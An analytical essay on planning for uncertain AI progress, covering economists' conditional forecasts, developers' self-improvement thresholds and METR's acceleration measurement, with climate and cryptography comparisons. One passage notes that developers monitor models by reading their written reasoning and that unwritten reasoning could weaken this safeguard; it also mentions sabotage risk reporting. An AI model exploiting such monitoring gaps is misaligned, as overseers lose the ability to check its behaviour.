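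The median economist thought the programme would raise participation in 2030 by 0.5 percentage points unconditionally and by 1 point if AI progress was rapid. The forecast effects on yearly growth were 0.1 and 0.2 points. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that one point of participation is about 2.76 million people.

Retraining could start without a forecast of whether the rapid branch will happen, because it seems to help either way. If its effect is 1 point in the rapid branch and 0.5 overall, its effect in the other cases must average about (0.5 − 0.14 × 1)/0.86, or 0.4 points. This treats medians as averages, so the result is approximate. Some economists also doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI improved. If they are right, the programme would be least reliable in the rapid branch, where the country would need it most.

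The ranking of policies can change between branches. In their unconditional forecasts, economists expected a "Manhattan Project for AI", costing 0.4% of national output a year, to add 0.3 percentage points to growth, three times as much as retraining. In the rapid scenario, they expected each policy to add 0.2 points. One economist noted that the project would also make rapid progress more likely. Testing policies within a branch misses this effect because it assumes the branch occurs, so a planner would have to estimate separately how each policy changes the branch's probability.

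About 72% of economists supported retraining, but only 14% supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wanted one. The researchers asked about support without specifying a scenario, so it is unclear whether more economists would support a job guarantee in the rapid branch, where they expected it to raise participation by 2 points instead of 1.

### What the scenarios can't separate

The scenarios combine research, software, writing, driving and robotics, so the forecasts can't show what a breakthrough in any one of them would do. A planner interested in continual learning, for example, can't tell how much of the extra growth in the rapid scenario would remain if AI learned on the job but robots stayed clumsy. Separate scenarios for thinking and physical work would have helped, but they would have made an already long questionnaire longer.

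The conditional forecasts also don't isolate the effects of AI. A world with rapid progress by 2030 probably also has plenty of investment and few serious interruptions to chip supplies, and both would raise growth on their own. The researchers' best-known figure, about 10 million lost jobs by 2050, comes from comparing participation of 55.0% in the rapid scenario with 59.2% in the slow one. They applied the 4.2-point gap to 270 million people, which gives about 11 million, and rounded down. They acknowledge that the scenarios may differ in more than AI, so the figure is best read as a difference between the two scenarios rather than an estimate of jobs lost because of AI.

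Some of the scenario descriptions may already be out of date. By May 2026, three months after the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least two working days. If freelance jobs resemble METR's tasks, AI had by then passed the slow scenario's software standard, which was to complete half of all one-day jobs. AI may still fall short on cost and reliability, and the slow scenario could remain the best overall match because of robots. But economists might well give that scenario less than 39% now.

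A second survey suggests that economists were already starting to expect faster progress. In February 2026, the institute put a shorter version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which forecasts AI's progress and effects every month. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, and slow progress a 25% chance, compared with about 40%. The panel has different members, so the difference may not come only from economists changing their minds. Its economists' median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%, as one would expect if rapid progress adds only about a percentage point to growth.

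### Other ways to ask conditional questions

LEAP has also asked experts when AGI will arrive, assuming that it arrives before 2100. In results the institute published in June 2026, the median date was 2050. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the condition would be met, meaning that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 50%), and the unconditional median date must be later than 2050. Reporting that experts expect AGI in 2050 leaves out the condition and gives too early a date.

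In the economic survey, economists suppose a certain level of AI and estimate its consequences. LEAP's forecasters instead estimate when AGI will arrive, supposing that it does, so a planner can't learn about the consequences from their dates.

The forecasting site Metaculus uses conditional pairs, which suit a named breakthrough better than the economic survey's format does. Forecasters answer the same question twice, once supposing that an event happens and once supposing that it doesn't. For example, they might forecast whether yearly growth will exceed 4% by 2035, first supposing that a leading company releases a model with continual learning by 2028, and then supposing that none does. The second forecast is a clear no-breakthrough baseline, which the economic survey lacks.

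Once the date passes, Metaculus cancels the question in each pair whose condition turned out to be false. Forecasts for an unlikely branch therefore usually go unscored, which gives people little reason to work hard on them. The economic survey has the same problem. By its economists' estimate, there is an 86% chance that nobody will be able to check their forecasts for the rapid scenario.

At the Threshold 2030 conference, economists worked inside scenarios that the organisers had assigned to them. An economist who considers rapid progress very unlikely can still contribute this way, without first settling that argument. The method doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so planners need another source for that. But if most disagreement is about what happens within a branch, as the survey suggests, economists probably need this kind of discussion more than another poll. Two people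 who forecast growth of 3% and 8% in the same scenario could find out whether they disagree about how fast firms will adopt AI or are imagining different AI systems.

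## Continuity assumptions and warning thresholds in AI developers' safety plans

Economists can discuss a branch without first agreeing on whether it will happen, but AI developers have to decide which path to build their safety measures for. Google DeepMind published its choice in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out five assumptions behind the company's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The fifth is "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as developers add computing power, data and research effort.

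The assumption is that ability rises smoothly with research inputs, however quickly those inputs grow. Suppose AI's ability normally rises by one point whenever research effort grows tenfold, which takes a year. If automated researchers make the same tenfold growth possible in a month, ability will rise by a point in a month. The trend over time would break sharply even though the relationship between ability and effort hadn't changed. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance that automated AI research will cause ability to jump sharply over calendar time, and they say this would be consistent with their assumption. They treat runaway acceleration as a separate possibility that the plan has to address.

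### What depends on continuity

If capabilities grow smoothly with inputs, Google DeepMind can test its safety measures on existing models and correct mistakes before the next models arrive. It can also extend current trends to predict which dangerous abilities are coming. For example, it could isolate its test environments better before any model can copy itself out of them. The company then needs to prepare only for the next few increases in scale, not yet for much more powerful systems.

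In their plan, Shah and colleagues consider a sudden improvement acceptable if it doesn't take a model from incapable to reliable in one step, if such surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and if each affects only a narrow ability. GPT-6 Astra's apparent jump in its ability to reason without writing anything down would probably count as narrow. But developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, so a jump in this ability could weaken a safeguard against many dangers.

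Shah and colleagues say that if capabilities became completely unpredictable, no company could feasibly protect against everything that might appear. They also say that a sufficiently new kind of AI would force them to reconsider their whole approach. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would be that new, so Google DeepMind leaves his scenario out of its plan rather than giving it a branch.

Even if the continuity assumption holds, safety work has to keep up with research. Suppose research becomes twelve times as fast, and AI speeds up 80% of safety work by the same factor while people do the other 20% at their old pace. Safety work overall would then be 1/(0.2 + 0.8/12), or 3.75, times as fast, less than a third of the research speedup. Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do the vast majority of the thinking in safety research. That would narrow the gap but also make people depend on AI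 to check AI.

### The evidence for continuity

The best evidence comes from averages over many tasks. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted overall benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points when training used ten times as much computing. Another predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing. Scores on single tasks sometimes jump, but most reported jumps are smaller than 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, and in both examples they give, training computing had increased about tenfold or more.

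The team also relies on AI Impacts' finding that large historical jumps were rare, and offers a reason for it. When thousands of researchers work on a technology, they divide it into many smaller problems. A leap on one problem usually improves the technology as a whole only a little, because the unsolved problems still limit it.

This evidence supports continuity within existing methods better than it supports the plan as a whole. An error of 20 points is large in a forecast of whether a model can carry out an attack, since a forecast of 60% would be compatible with both 40% and 80%. Shah and colleagues also admit that researchers may pick out the smoother measures, on which sudden leaps disappear, only afterwards. Their most practical worry is that somebody outside the company might find a cheap technique that makes an already released model much more capable. Users everywhere would then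 have abilities that nobody had tested for safety. A planner could easily make this a named branch, because the event is specific and the developer could prepare a response, such as restricting access.

### OpenAI's change of view

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to see AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when systems that solved toy problems would become able to change the world. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

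The change from expecting one sudden breakthrough to expecting gradual progress affected when OpenAI released its models. A company that expects a sudden breakthrough can only practise for it, by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2. If it expects gradual progress instead, it can release each system, watch what people do with it, and learn how to make the next one safe, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

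The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accused OpenAI of "doublespeak" about timelines. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that forecasters usually use "continuous" to mean in line with past trends. A series of steadily more useful systems could instead accelerate until each one arrived before anyone had learned much from the last, and iterative deployment would then stop working. A later essay from OpenAI makes this more than a theoretical problem, because its writer strongly expects that the recent pace could continue into recursive self-improvement and that the next few years will probably bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones.

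### Thresholds for runaway research

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have a warning threshold for this departure from the trend. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It counts the threshold for automated research as met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

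The acceleration test has two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares the new rate with two rates of progress without significant help from AI, the one it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", such that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

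Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, for a combined gain of 9 times. A year at double speed must therefore bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough to achieve this.

Anthropic says this threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February it described the threshold as compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research much faster but other factors slowed it by as much, keeping overall progress constant, because the trend might simply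 continue.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks. The company was revising the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

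| | Sign in what AI can do | Sign in the pace of progress | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaces all its researchers and research engineers | Twice the earlier pace | Stronger security, monitoring and outside review; delay only in some cases |
| OpenAI, High | Works like a good assistant for every researcher | None | Safeguards before release and stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperforms human research scientists | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | Safeguards during development, which stops until OpenAI has specified them |

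OpenAI's response at its Critical threshold is stricter than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's pace test is much harder to meet. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, examine its models' behaviour systematically and have at least one outside expert review its risk report. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also commits at its own threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, though Anthropic says those goals are not hard commitments.

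Whether Anthropic would delay a model depends on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control or until it no longer has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. In a close race with careless competitors, it promises only to consider stopping.

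### Dividing the credit for a doubling

The hardest part of Anthropic's test is deciding how much of an acceleration comes from AI. Suppose that in one year a company has 50% more researchers and twice as much computing for experiments, and that its rate of progress doubles. A simple model of the rate, R, is

R = k × (staff × AI boost)ᵃ × computingᵃ,

where k is a constant, the AI boost is the number of times more productive AI makes each researcher, and a measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort. (A realistic model would use different exponents for staff and computing.)

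If a is 0.5, the extra staff and computing alone would multiply the rate by (1.5 × 2)^0.5, or 1.73. To double the rate, AI has to supply only the remaining factor of 2/1.73, or 1.15, which requires researchers to be 1.33 times as productive. If a is 0.25, the staff and computing give a factor of only 1.32, so AI must supply a factor of 1.52, which requires researchers to be 5.3 times as productive. A company would report the same doubling in either case, and nobody knows a well enough to say which case is real.

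Even when every number is known, AI's share of the credit depends on whether its contribution is added first or last. With a at 0.5, adding AI first raises the rate from 1 to 1.15, so AI gets credit for 15% of the total increase. Adding it last raises the rate from 1.73 to 2, so AI gets credit for 27%. Anthropic doesn't define "substantially attributable", so reasonable people could reach different answers from these two figures.

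The other comparison is also ambiguous. If the pace Anthropic "would expect" without AI already accounts for the extra staff and computing, then AI must double the pace of progress by itself, and neither example comes close to that. If Anthropic expects the old pace to continue, both examples meet the first condition, and the decision depends on what the speedup is attributed to.

### What METR found at Anthropic

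METR, an outside organization, has now tried to make this measurement. It investigated research at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had reached 1.9 times the earlier pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80%.

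By these figures, Anthropic is very close to its threshold of 2 on one reading and some way below it on the other. If the old pace was 1, the acceleration added 0.9, of which AI contributed 0.72, so the pace without AI would have been 1.18. The actual pace is 1.9 times the old one but only 1.6 times the pace expected without AI. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.8 and about 2.1, which would meet the threshold on both readings. The evidence is not enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

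Measures of researchers' work show much larger gains. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Their estimates are informal, and the newest models were not in use for most of the year that METR measured. But the gap between 12 and 1.9 also suggests that much of the extra output doesn't lead to better models, or that something else limits progress. Lines of code and self-reported productivity are therefore unreliable measures of the pace of progress for planning.

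UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report on the company's amended filing for its share offering. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it might soon reach the threshold, but that it was still evaluating the data and had not identified any current model as exceeding it. It also acknowledged that it had not always recognised significant accelerations immediately and might fail to do so again.

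### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace is not necessarily the start of a runaway process. AI could make research twice as fast once and then help no further, which would be a change of slope. For the acceleration to continue by itself, each improvement in AI has to bring forward the next one. Shah and colleagues explain the condition with a standard model from the economics of growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort. Then

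growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here θ is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing, effort grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

These figures assume β = 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If r is 0.83, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last, and the acceleration fades. The OECD's rule that each doubling takes 10% less time corresponds to an r of about 1.15.

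The value 0.83 is Ege Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer chess. Its standard error is 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12 and includes values both below and above 1. Their median estimates for computer vision and three other fields were above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the need for experiments, which biases its estimates of speed upward, and growth in computing, which biases them downward.

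METR's investigation doesn't provide the missing number. Human researchers still controlled the work at Anthropic, and most of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant, so full automation may affect the pace of progress differently. METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more, and it found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress. These findings make a self-sustaining loop more plausible, but one year of faster progress can't show whether the next improvement will come even sooner.

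Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind take a similar position in *From AGI to ASI*. They say that growth of this kind usually meets some friction and levels off long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when that would happen in AI research. They recommend tracking measures of research automation and of these frictions, because doing so would require few resources and could greatly improve forecasts.

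### How much warning a threshold gives

Anthropic's pace test confirms that research has already accelerated, but it could still give warning of the larger acceleration that might follow. The same growth model shows how much. When r is above 1, the growth rate at time t is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − t/T),

where g₀ is the starting rate and T is the time at which the model predicts infinite growth. The rate reaches 2g₀ at exactly half of T. If the pace takes a year to double, only one more year remains. Real growth would hit some limit before then, so the end date in this table is an outer bound on the time available, within the model.

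| Sign | Month | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| Pace has doubled | 12 | 12 |
| Developer recognises the doubling six months later | 18 | 6 |
| Pace is five times the original | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Pace has stayed at least that high for three months | 22.2 | 1.8 |

Six months is a realistic delay, since a doubled pace would take about that long to stand out on Epoch's index. That delay would use up half the warning that Anthropic's test provides. OpenAI's lagging indicator would come too late to be much use in this example. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would have built about three generations of models during the three months it waited for confirmation.

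Both companies have ways to act earlier. Anthropic can act on a doubling that it expects but hasn't observed, and OpenAI's leading indicator depends on what an AI agent can do, not on how fast progress is. These are better warning signs, but they leave more to the company's judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of its research threshold, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

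OpenAI took a similar approach to a different danger that August, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model. A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger will have more false alarms than one that waits for proof, but it will also have more time to respond. The same rule would suit self-improvement, where waiting is especially risky because each month of delay brings more progress than the last.

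Critics object that the companies apply these tests to themselves. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers but not for self-improvement. It also criticises OpenAI for not defining a superhuman research scientist or which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical capability level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's policy and says the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

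Anthropic's defence is that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will reveal these abilities or which safeguards will be enough. It also argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The first argument is convincing, given how often Anthropic has had to reword its threshold. The second is a good reason to make a pause conditional on what competitors do, but it doesn't justify letting a company decide alone whether it has crossed a threshold. METR's investigation shows that outsiders can do much of the measuring.

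OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some work in 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with security incidents. Anthropic had not declared its research threshold crossed, so developers can slow down for other reasons.

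According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed on 30 November that all developers share the same capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each level, including, at the first level, that they could still monitor their models. OpenAI would set the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

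Perplexity would give poor warning of some breakthroughs. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models produced the clearest break in Epoch's index since GPT-4, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could have missed it. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations. To give early warning, these would have to include tests of complete systems, with all the reasoning time and software tools that their developers use internally.

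## Planning for a named event in climate science and cryptography

Years ago, climate scientists and cryptographers named the events they wanted to prepare for, and governments already spend money preparing for them. Climate scientists worry that Antarctic ice could collapse much faster than their main projection allows, and cryptographers worry that somebody will build a quantum computer able to break the encryption that protects banks, governments and ordinary messages. AI developers are still working out how to recognise the event they want to prepare for.

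### A separate line for fast ice loss

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. Its Sixth Assessment Report (2021) projects sea level under several greenhouse gas emissions scenarios. In 2100, the sea will likely be 0.63 to 1.01 m above its 1995–2014 average if emissions are very high, and 0.32 to 0.62 m above it if they are low. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

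The projected range for sea level rise under very high emissions is close to a continuation of the trend. Between 1993 and 2018, satellites measured a rise of about 3.25 mm a year, and that rate was increasing by about 0.09 mm a year each year. Extending the rate and its acceleration to 2100 gives a rise of 0.73 m, slightly below the projection's median of 0.77 m.

The IPCC then gives a second set of numbers that allows for two ways Antarctic ice might retreat much faster. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on bedrock far below sea level, and its edges float as ice shelves, which hold back the ice behind them. In marine ice sheet instability, the line where the ice starts to float moves inland onto deeper bedrock. The ice there is thicker and flows into the sea faster, so the line retreats further. In marine ice cliff instability, a shelf breaks up and exposes a cliff so tall that it collapses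 under its own weight. If the ice behind it is at least as tall, that collapses too. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration's *Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier and sea-level rise* (2025) estimates that losing this part of the ice sheet entirely would raise sea level by more than 3 m.

Nobody has a well-tested model of these processes, so the IPCC used two imperfect substitutes: a survey of experts' judgments and a computer model that includes collapsing ice cliffs. The table gives the middle two thirds of each set of results for very high emissions.

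| Method | Rise by 2100 | Rise by 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-understood processes only | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |
| Expert judgment of the ice sheets | 0.70–1.60 m | 1.22–2.94 m |
| Model with collapsing ice cliffs | 0.82–1.19 m | 2.57–4.82 m |
| All three combined | 0.63–1.60 m | 0.98–4.82 m |

The combined range runs from the lowest lower end of the individual ranges to the highest upper end. A wider version, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, reaches 2.3 m in 2100. The upper end comes from the experts for 2100 and from the cliff model for 2150, so new evidence against collapsing cliffs would affect the 2150 range much more.

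In the summary for policymakers, the IPCC draws the upper end of the combined range as a dashed line outside the shaded band that marks the likely range. According to the caption, confidence in these processes is too low for the line to be part of a likely range. Drawing the line separately also helps regional planners, who usually simplify the IPCC's projections. With a single wide band, they could easily have lost the difference between uncertainty that scientists can measure and uncertainty that they can't.

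The likely range is therefore a baseline calculated without the branch, but it doesn't rule the branch out. The IPCC claims at least a 66% chance that the true figure will fall inside the range, which leaves up to a 16% chance of a higher one. It calls fast ice loss a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline but says that nobody can robustly quantify the chance that these processes will raise the sea further before 2100. "Low" is therefore a loose judgment, and planners shouldn't read the 1.60 m as a level that the sea has a 17% chance of exceeding.

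In the storyline, strong warming breaks up the ice shelves early, both instabilities begin across Antarctica, and Greenland melts faster than expected. Sea level could reach the high end if one or two of the Antarctic processes were as bad as they plausibly could be, or if several were moderately bad. All of them depend on warming, so they would tend to happen together. If five such processes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000, but with a shared cause it could be nearly 10%. AI planners face the same problem, since one advance could speed up research, programming and robotics together.

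### What coastal planners do with it

The IPCC recommends the high-end numbers to people with a low tolerance for risk, such as those who protect coastal cities or invest in long-lived infrastructure. These planners can use the storyline to stress-test a plan, as British government departments do with AI scenarios, but the numbers also give engineers heights and dates to design for.

Suppose a sea wall can handle a 1 m rise in sea level. Under the main projection for very high emissions, the sea will probably pass that level between about 2100 and 2150. With fast ice loss, it could pass it by about 2080, or even 2070. If a replacement takes twenty years to plan and build, the city must be ready to start by 2060 or earlier, instead of 2080. The fast-ice-loss branch matters much less for a structure that will be replaced in 2050, because the upper ends of the two ranges for that year are only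 11 cm apart.

High-end estimates of sea-level rise are more useful when planners help to choose them. In a study that brought scientists and practitioners together, van de Wal (2022) estimated a rise of up to 1.6 m by 2100 and 10.4 m by 2300 under high emissions. The study emphasized when the ice shelves collapse more than the instabilities that follow.

The IPCC also identifies Thwaites Glacier, in West Antarctica, as a place to watch for early warnings. At its present rate of retreat, the glacier would reach deeper bedrock in about 30 years, and signs of faster ice loss might be visible there within a few decades. The IPCC doesn't specify a rate of retreat at which a city should start raising its walls, so planners have to set their own warning thresholds.

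### Later evidence on the ice cliffs

Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) have since tested the most dramatic part of the storyline in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice*, simulating Thwaites with three independent ice models. The earlier cliff model assumed that cliffs begin to fail when they rise 80 m above the sea. The new simulations used a rule based on more detailed physics, which puts the limit at 135 m but lets very tall cliffs collapse faster.

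In the first experiment, the researchers removed the floating ice all at once and ran the models for 100 years. The front of the glacier stayed almost where it was. Only a few stretches of cliff exceeded 135 m, and ice broke off them at no more than 6 or 7 m a day. Without the floating ice, the glacier sped up by as much as 3 km a year, or about 8 m a day, so ice generally reached the cliff faster than it could break off. The faster flow stretched the ice and thinned it by more than 100 m a year in places, which lowered the cliff.

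In the second experiment, the researchers forced the glacier back onto deeper bedrock for 50 years, then removed the shelf. Many of the cliffs were now above the limit, but the retreat again stopped within a few years. The researchers calculated that ice would have to break off 25 times as fast to start a runaway retreat.

They chose worst-case settings, but the rule probably underestimates how easily cliffs fail, as its developers acknowledged. Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, avoided this weakness by using the older rule, under which cliffs fail more easily. The retreat still reversed quickly on fast-flowing glaciers. In slow-flowing areas, the older rule produced a retreat that nobody observes today, which is a good reason to distrust that rule. The two studies are not fully independent, because Gudmundsson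 worked on both.

The ice sheet remains at risk despite both results. Morlighem and colleagues stress that the other instability, in which the ice retreats onto deeper bedrock, could still raise the sea quickly over several centuries. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) reports that today's warming may already have committed about 40% of West Antarctica's ice to long-term loss. CPOM's *How satellite altimetry is improving projections of Antarctic ice loss* (2026) describes a projection in which Thwaites loses 180 to 200 billion tons of ice a year by 2067. That is nearly as much as all of Antarctica loses now, but it would raise the sea by only about half a millimetre a year.

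Planners can adjust the branch without changing the baseline. If they drop the cliff model from the table, the upper end for 2150 falls from 4.82 m to 2.94 m, and the likely range doesn't change. The upper end for 2100 stays at 1.60 m because it came from the experts. But the experts gave their estimates after the cliff hypothesis became well known, and they might give lower ones today.

### Secrets that outlast their encryption

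Cryptographers face a different kind of sudden event, the arrival of a quantum computer large enough to break RSA. RSA is one of the most common systems for public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. The recipient publishes a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone can use the number to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the primes. Ordinary computers can't find the primes of a 2,048-bit number, which has 617 digits, in any useful length of time. A large enough quantum computer could find them with a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. It could also forge the digital signatures that prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software.

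No such machine is known to exist. But a spy can copy encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once the machine arrives. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, therefore argued that organisations with long-lived secrets should replace their encryption especially early. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* gives the rule named after him. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and the machine is z years away, an organisation is in trouble when

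x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption will take 8 years, and a machine that can break the old encryption will exist in 15. The first two periods add up to 18 years, so the hospital is already three years late. Anything it sends with the old encryption after year 5 must stay secret beyond year 15, when the machine can read it. A message sent in year 8, just before the replacement ends, must stay secret until year 18 but is exposed for the last three years. To avoid this, the hospital must finish the replacement in five years or send less sensitive data in the meantime.

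For many signatures, x is close to zero, because a forger can't impersonate somebody in a past conversation. The sum is then only 8, which leaves the hospital seven years to spare. The same breakthrough can therefore require action now for one use but not for another.

The value of z can also fall suddenly without any improvement in hardware. In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million noisy qubits could break 2048-bit RSA (*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*). A qubit is the quantum version of a bit, and "noisy" means it makes errors. Six years later, Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million (*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, 2025).

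Much of the reduction in the machine's size comes from using less memory and performing more operations. A quantum computer combines many noisy qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. The 2019 method needs about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion of the most demanding basic operations. The 2025 method needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion of those operations, two and a half times as many.

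If engineers doubled the number of usable qubits every year, a twentyfold reduction in the number needed would bring the machine forward by 4.3 years (log₂20). For the hospital, z would fall from 15 years to 10.7, making it more than seven years late instead of three. Someone who tracked only the size of quantum computers would have missed this change, and AI forecasters who track only computing power could similarly miss a better algorithm.

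### Migration dates and expert odds

The United States already has a draft schedule for the replacement. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent ten years selecting and standardising encryption that experts believe quantum computers can't break. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) sets out NIST's plan for retiring the old methods. According to Regenscheid (2026), the plan proposes that NIST discourage their use after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the plan as a draft in August 2026.

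The government has since set firmer deadlines for its own agencies. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), speeds up the replacement across the country. Two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, gave agencies 120 days to submit plans. Agencies must protect the exchange of encryption keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, replace digital signatures there in 2031 and finish everything else by 2035. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

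The order of the deadlines makes sense under Mosca's inequality, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later, but can't forge signatures until they have the machine. The dates look rather late for long-lived secrets. A file sent with the old encryption at the end of 2030 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody has the machine before the end of 2040. In the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts put the chance of such a machine at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. By their estimates, the file will more likely than not be readable before the ten years are up.

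These estimates need some caution. Each range runs between optimistic and pessimistic readings of the experts' answers, so it doesn't include the chance that the experts are wrong as a group. A review of the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026) names Mosca as one of the report's two writers and as chief executive of evolutionQ, which conducts the survey with the Global Risk Institute. The institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ sells products for protecting against quantum computers.

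Mosca's earlier forecast may have been too early. In 2015 he gave a 1 in 7 chance that quantum computers would break some important public-key encryption by 2026, and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. The first date has almost passed without any public sign of such a machine, but this is only weak evidence against him, since he thought it probably wouldn't exist by then. The latest survey is stronger evidence. It gives only a 28–49% chance by the mid-2030s, so its experts expect the machine later than he did. It was still reasonable for an organisation to begin replacing its encryption in 2015 because of his numbers, since the case for starting did not depend on an exact date.

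### The break-even probability

A simple calculation shows how exact the probability has to be. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss if the event happens without it, and p the probability of the event. Doing nothing costs pL on average. If the precaution prevents the whole loss, taking it costs C. The precaution is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L.

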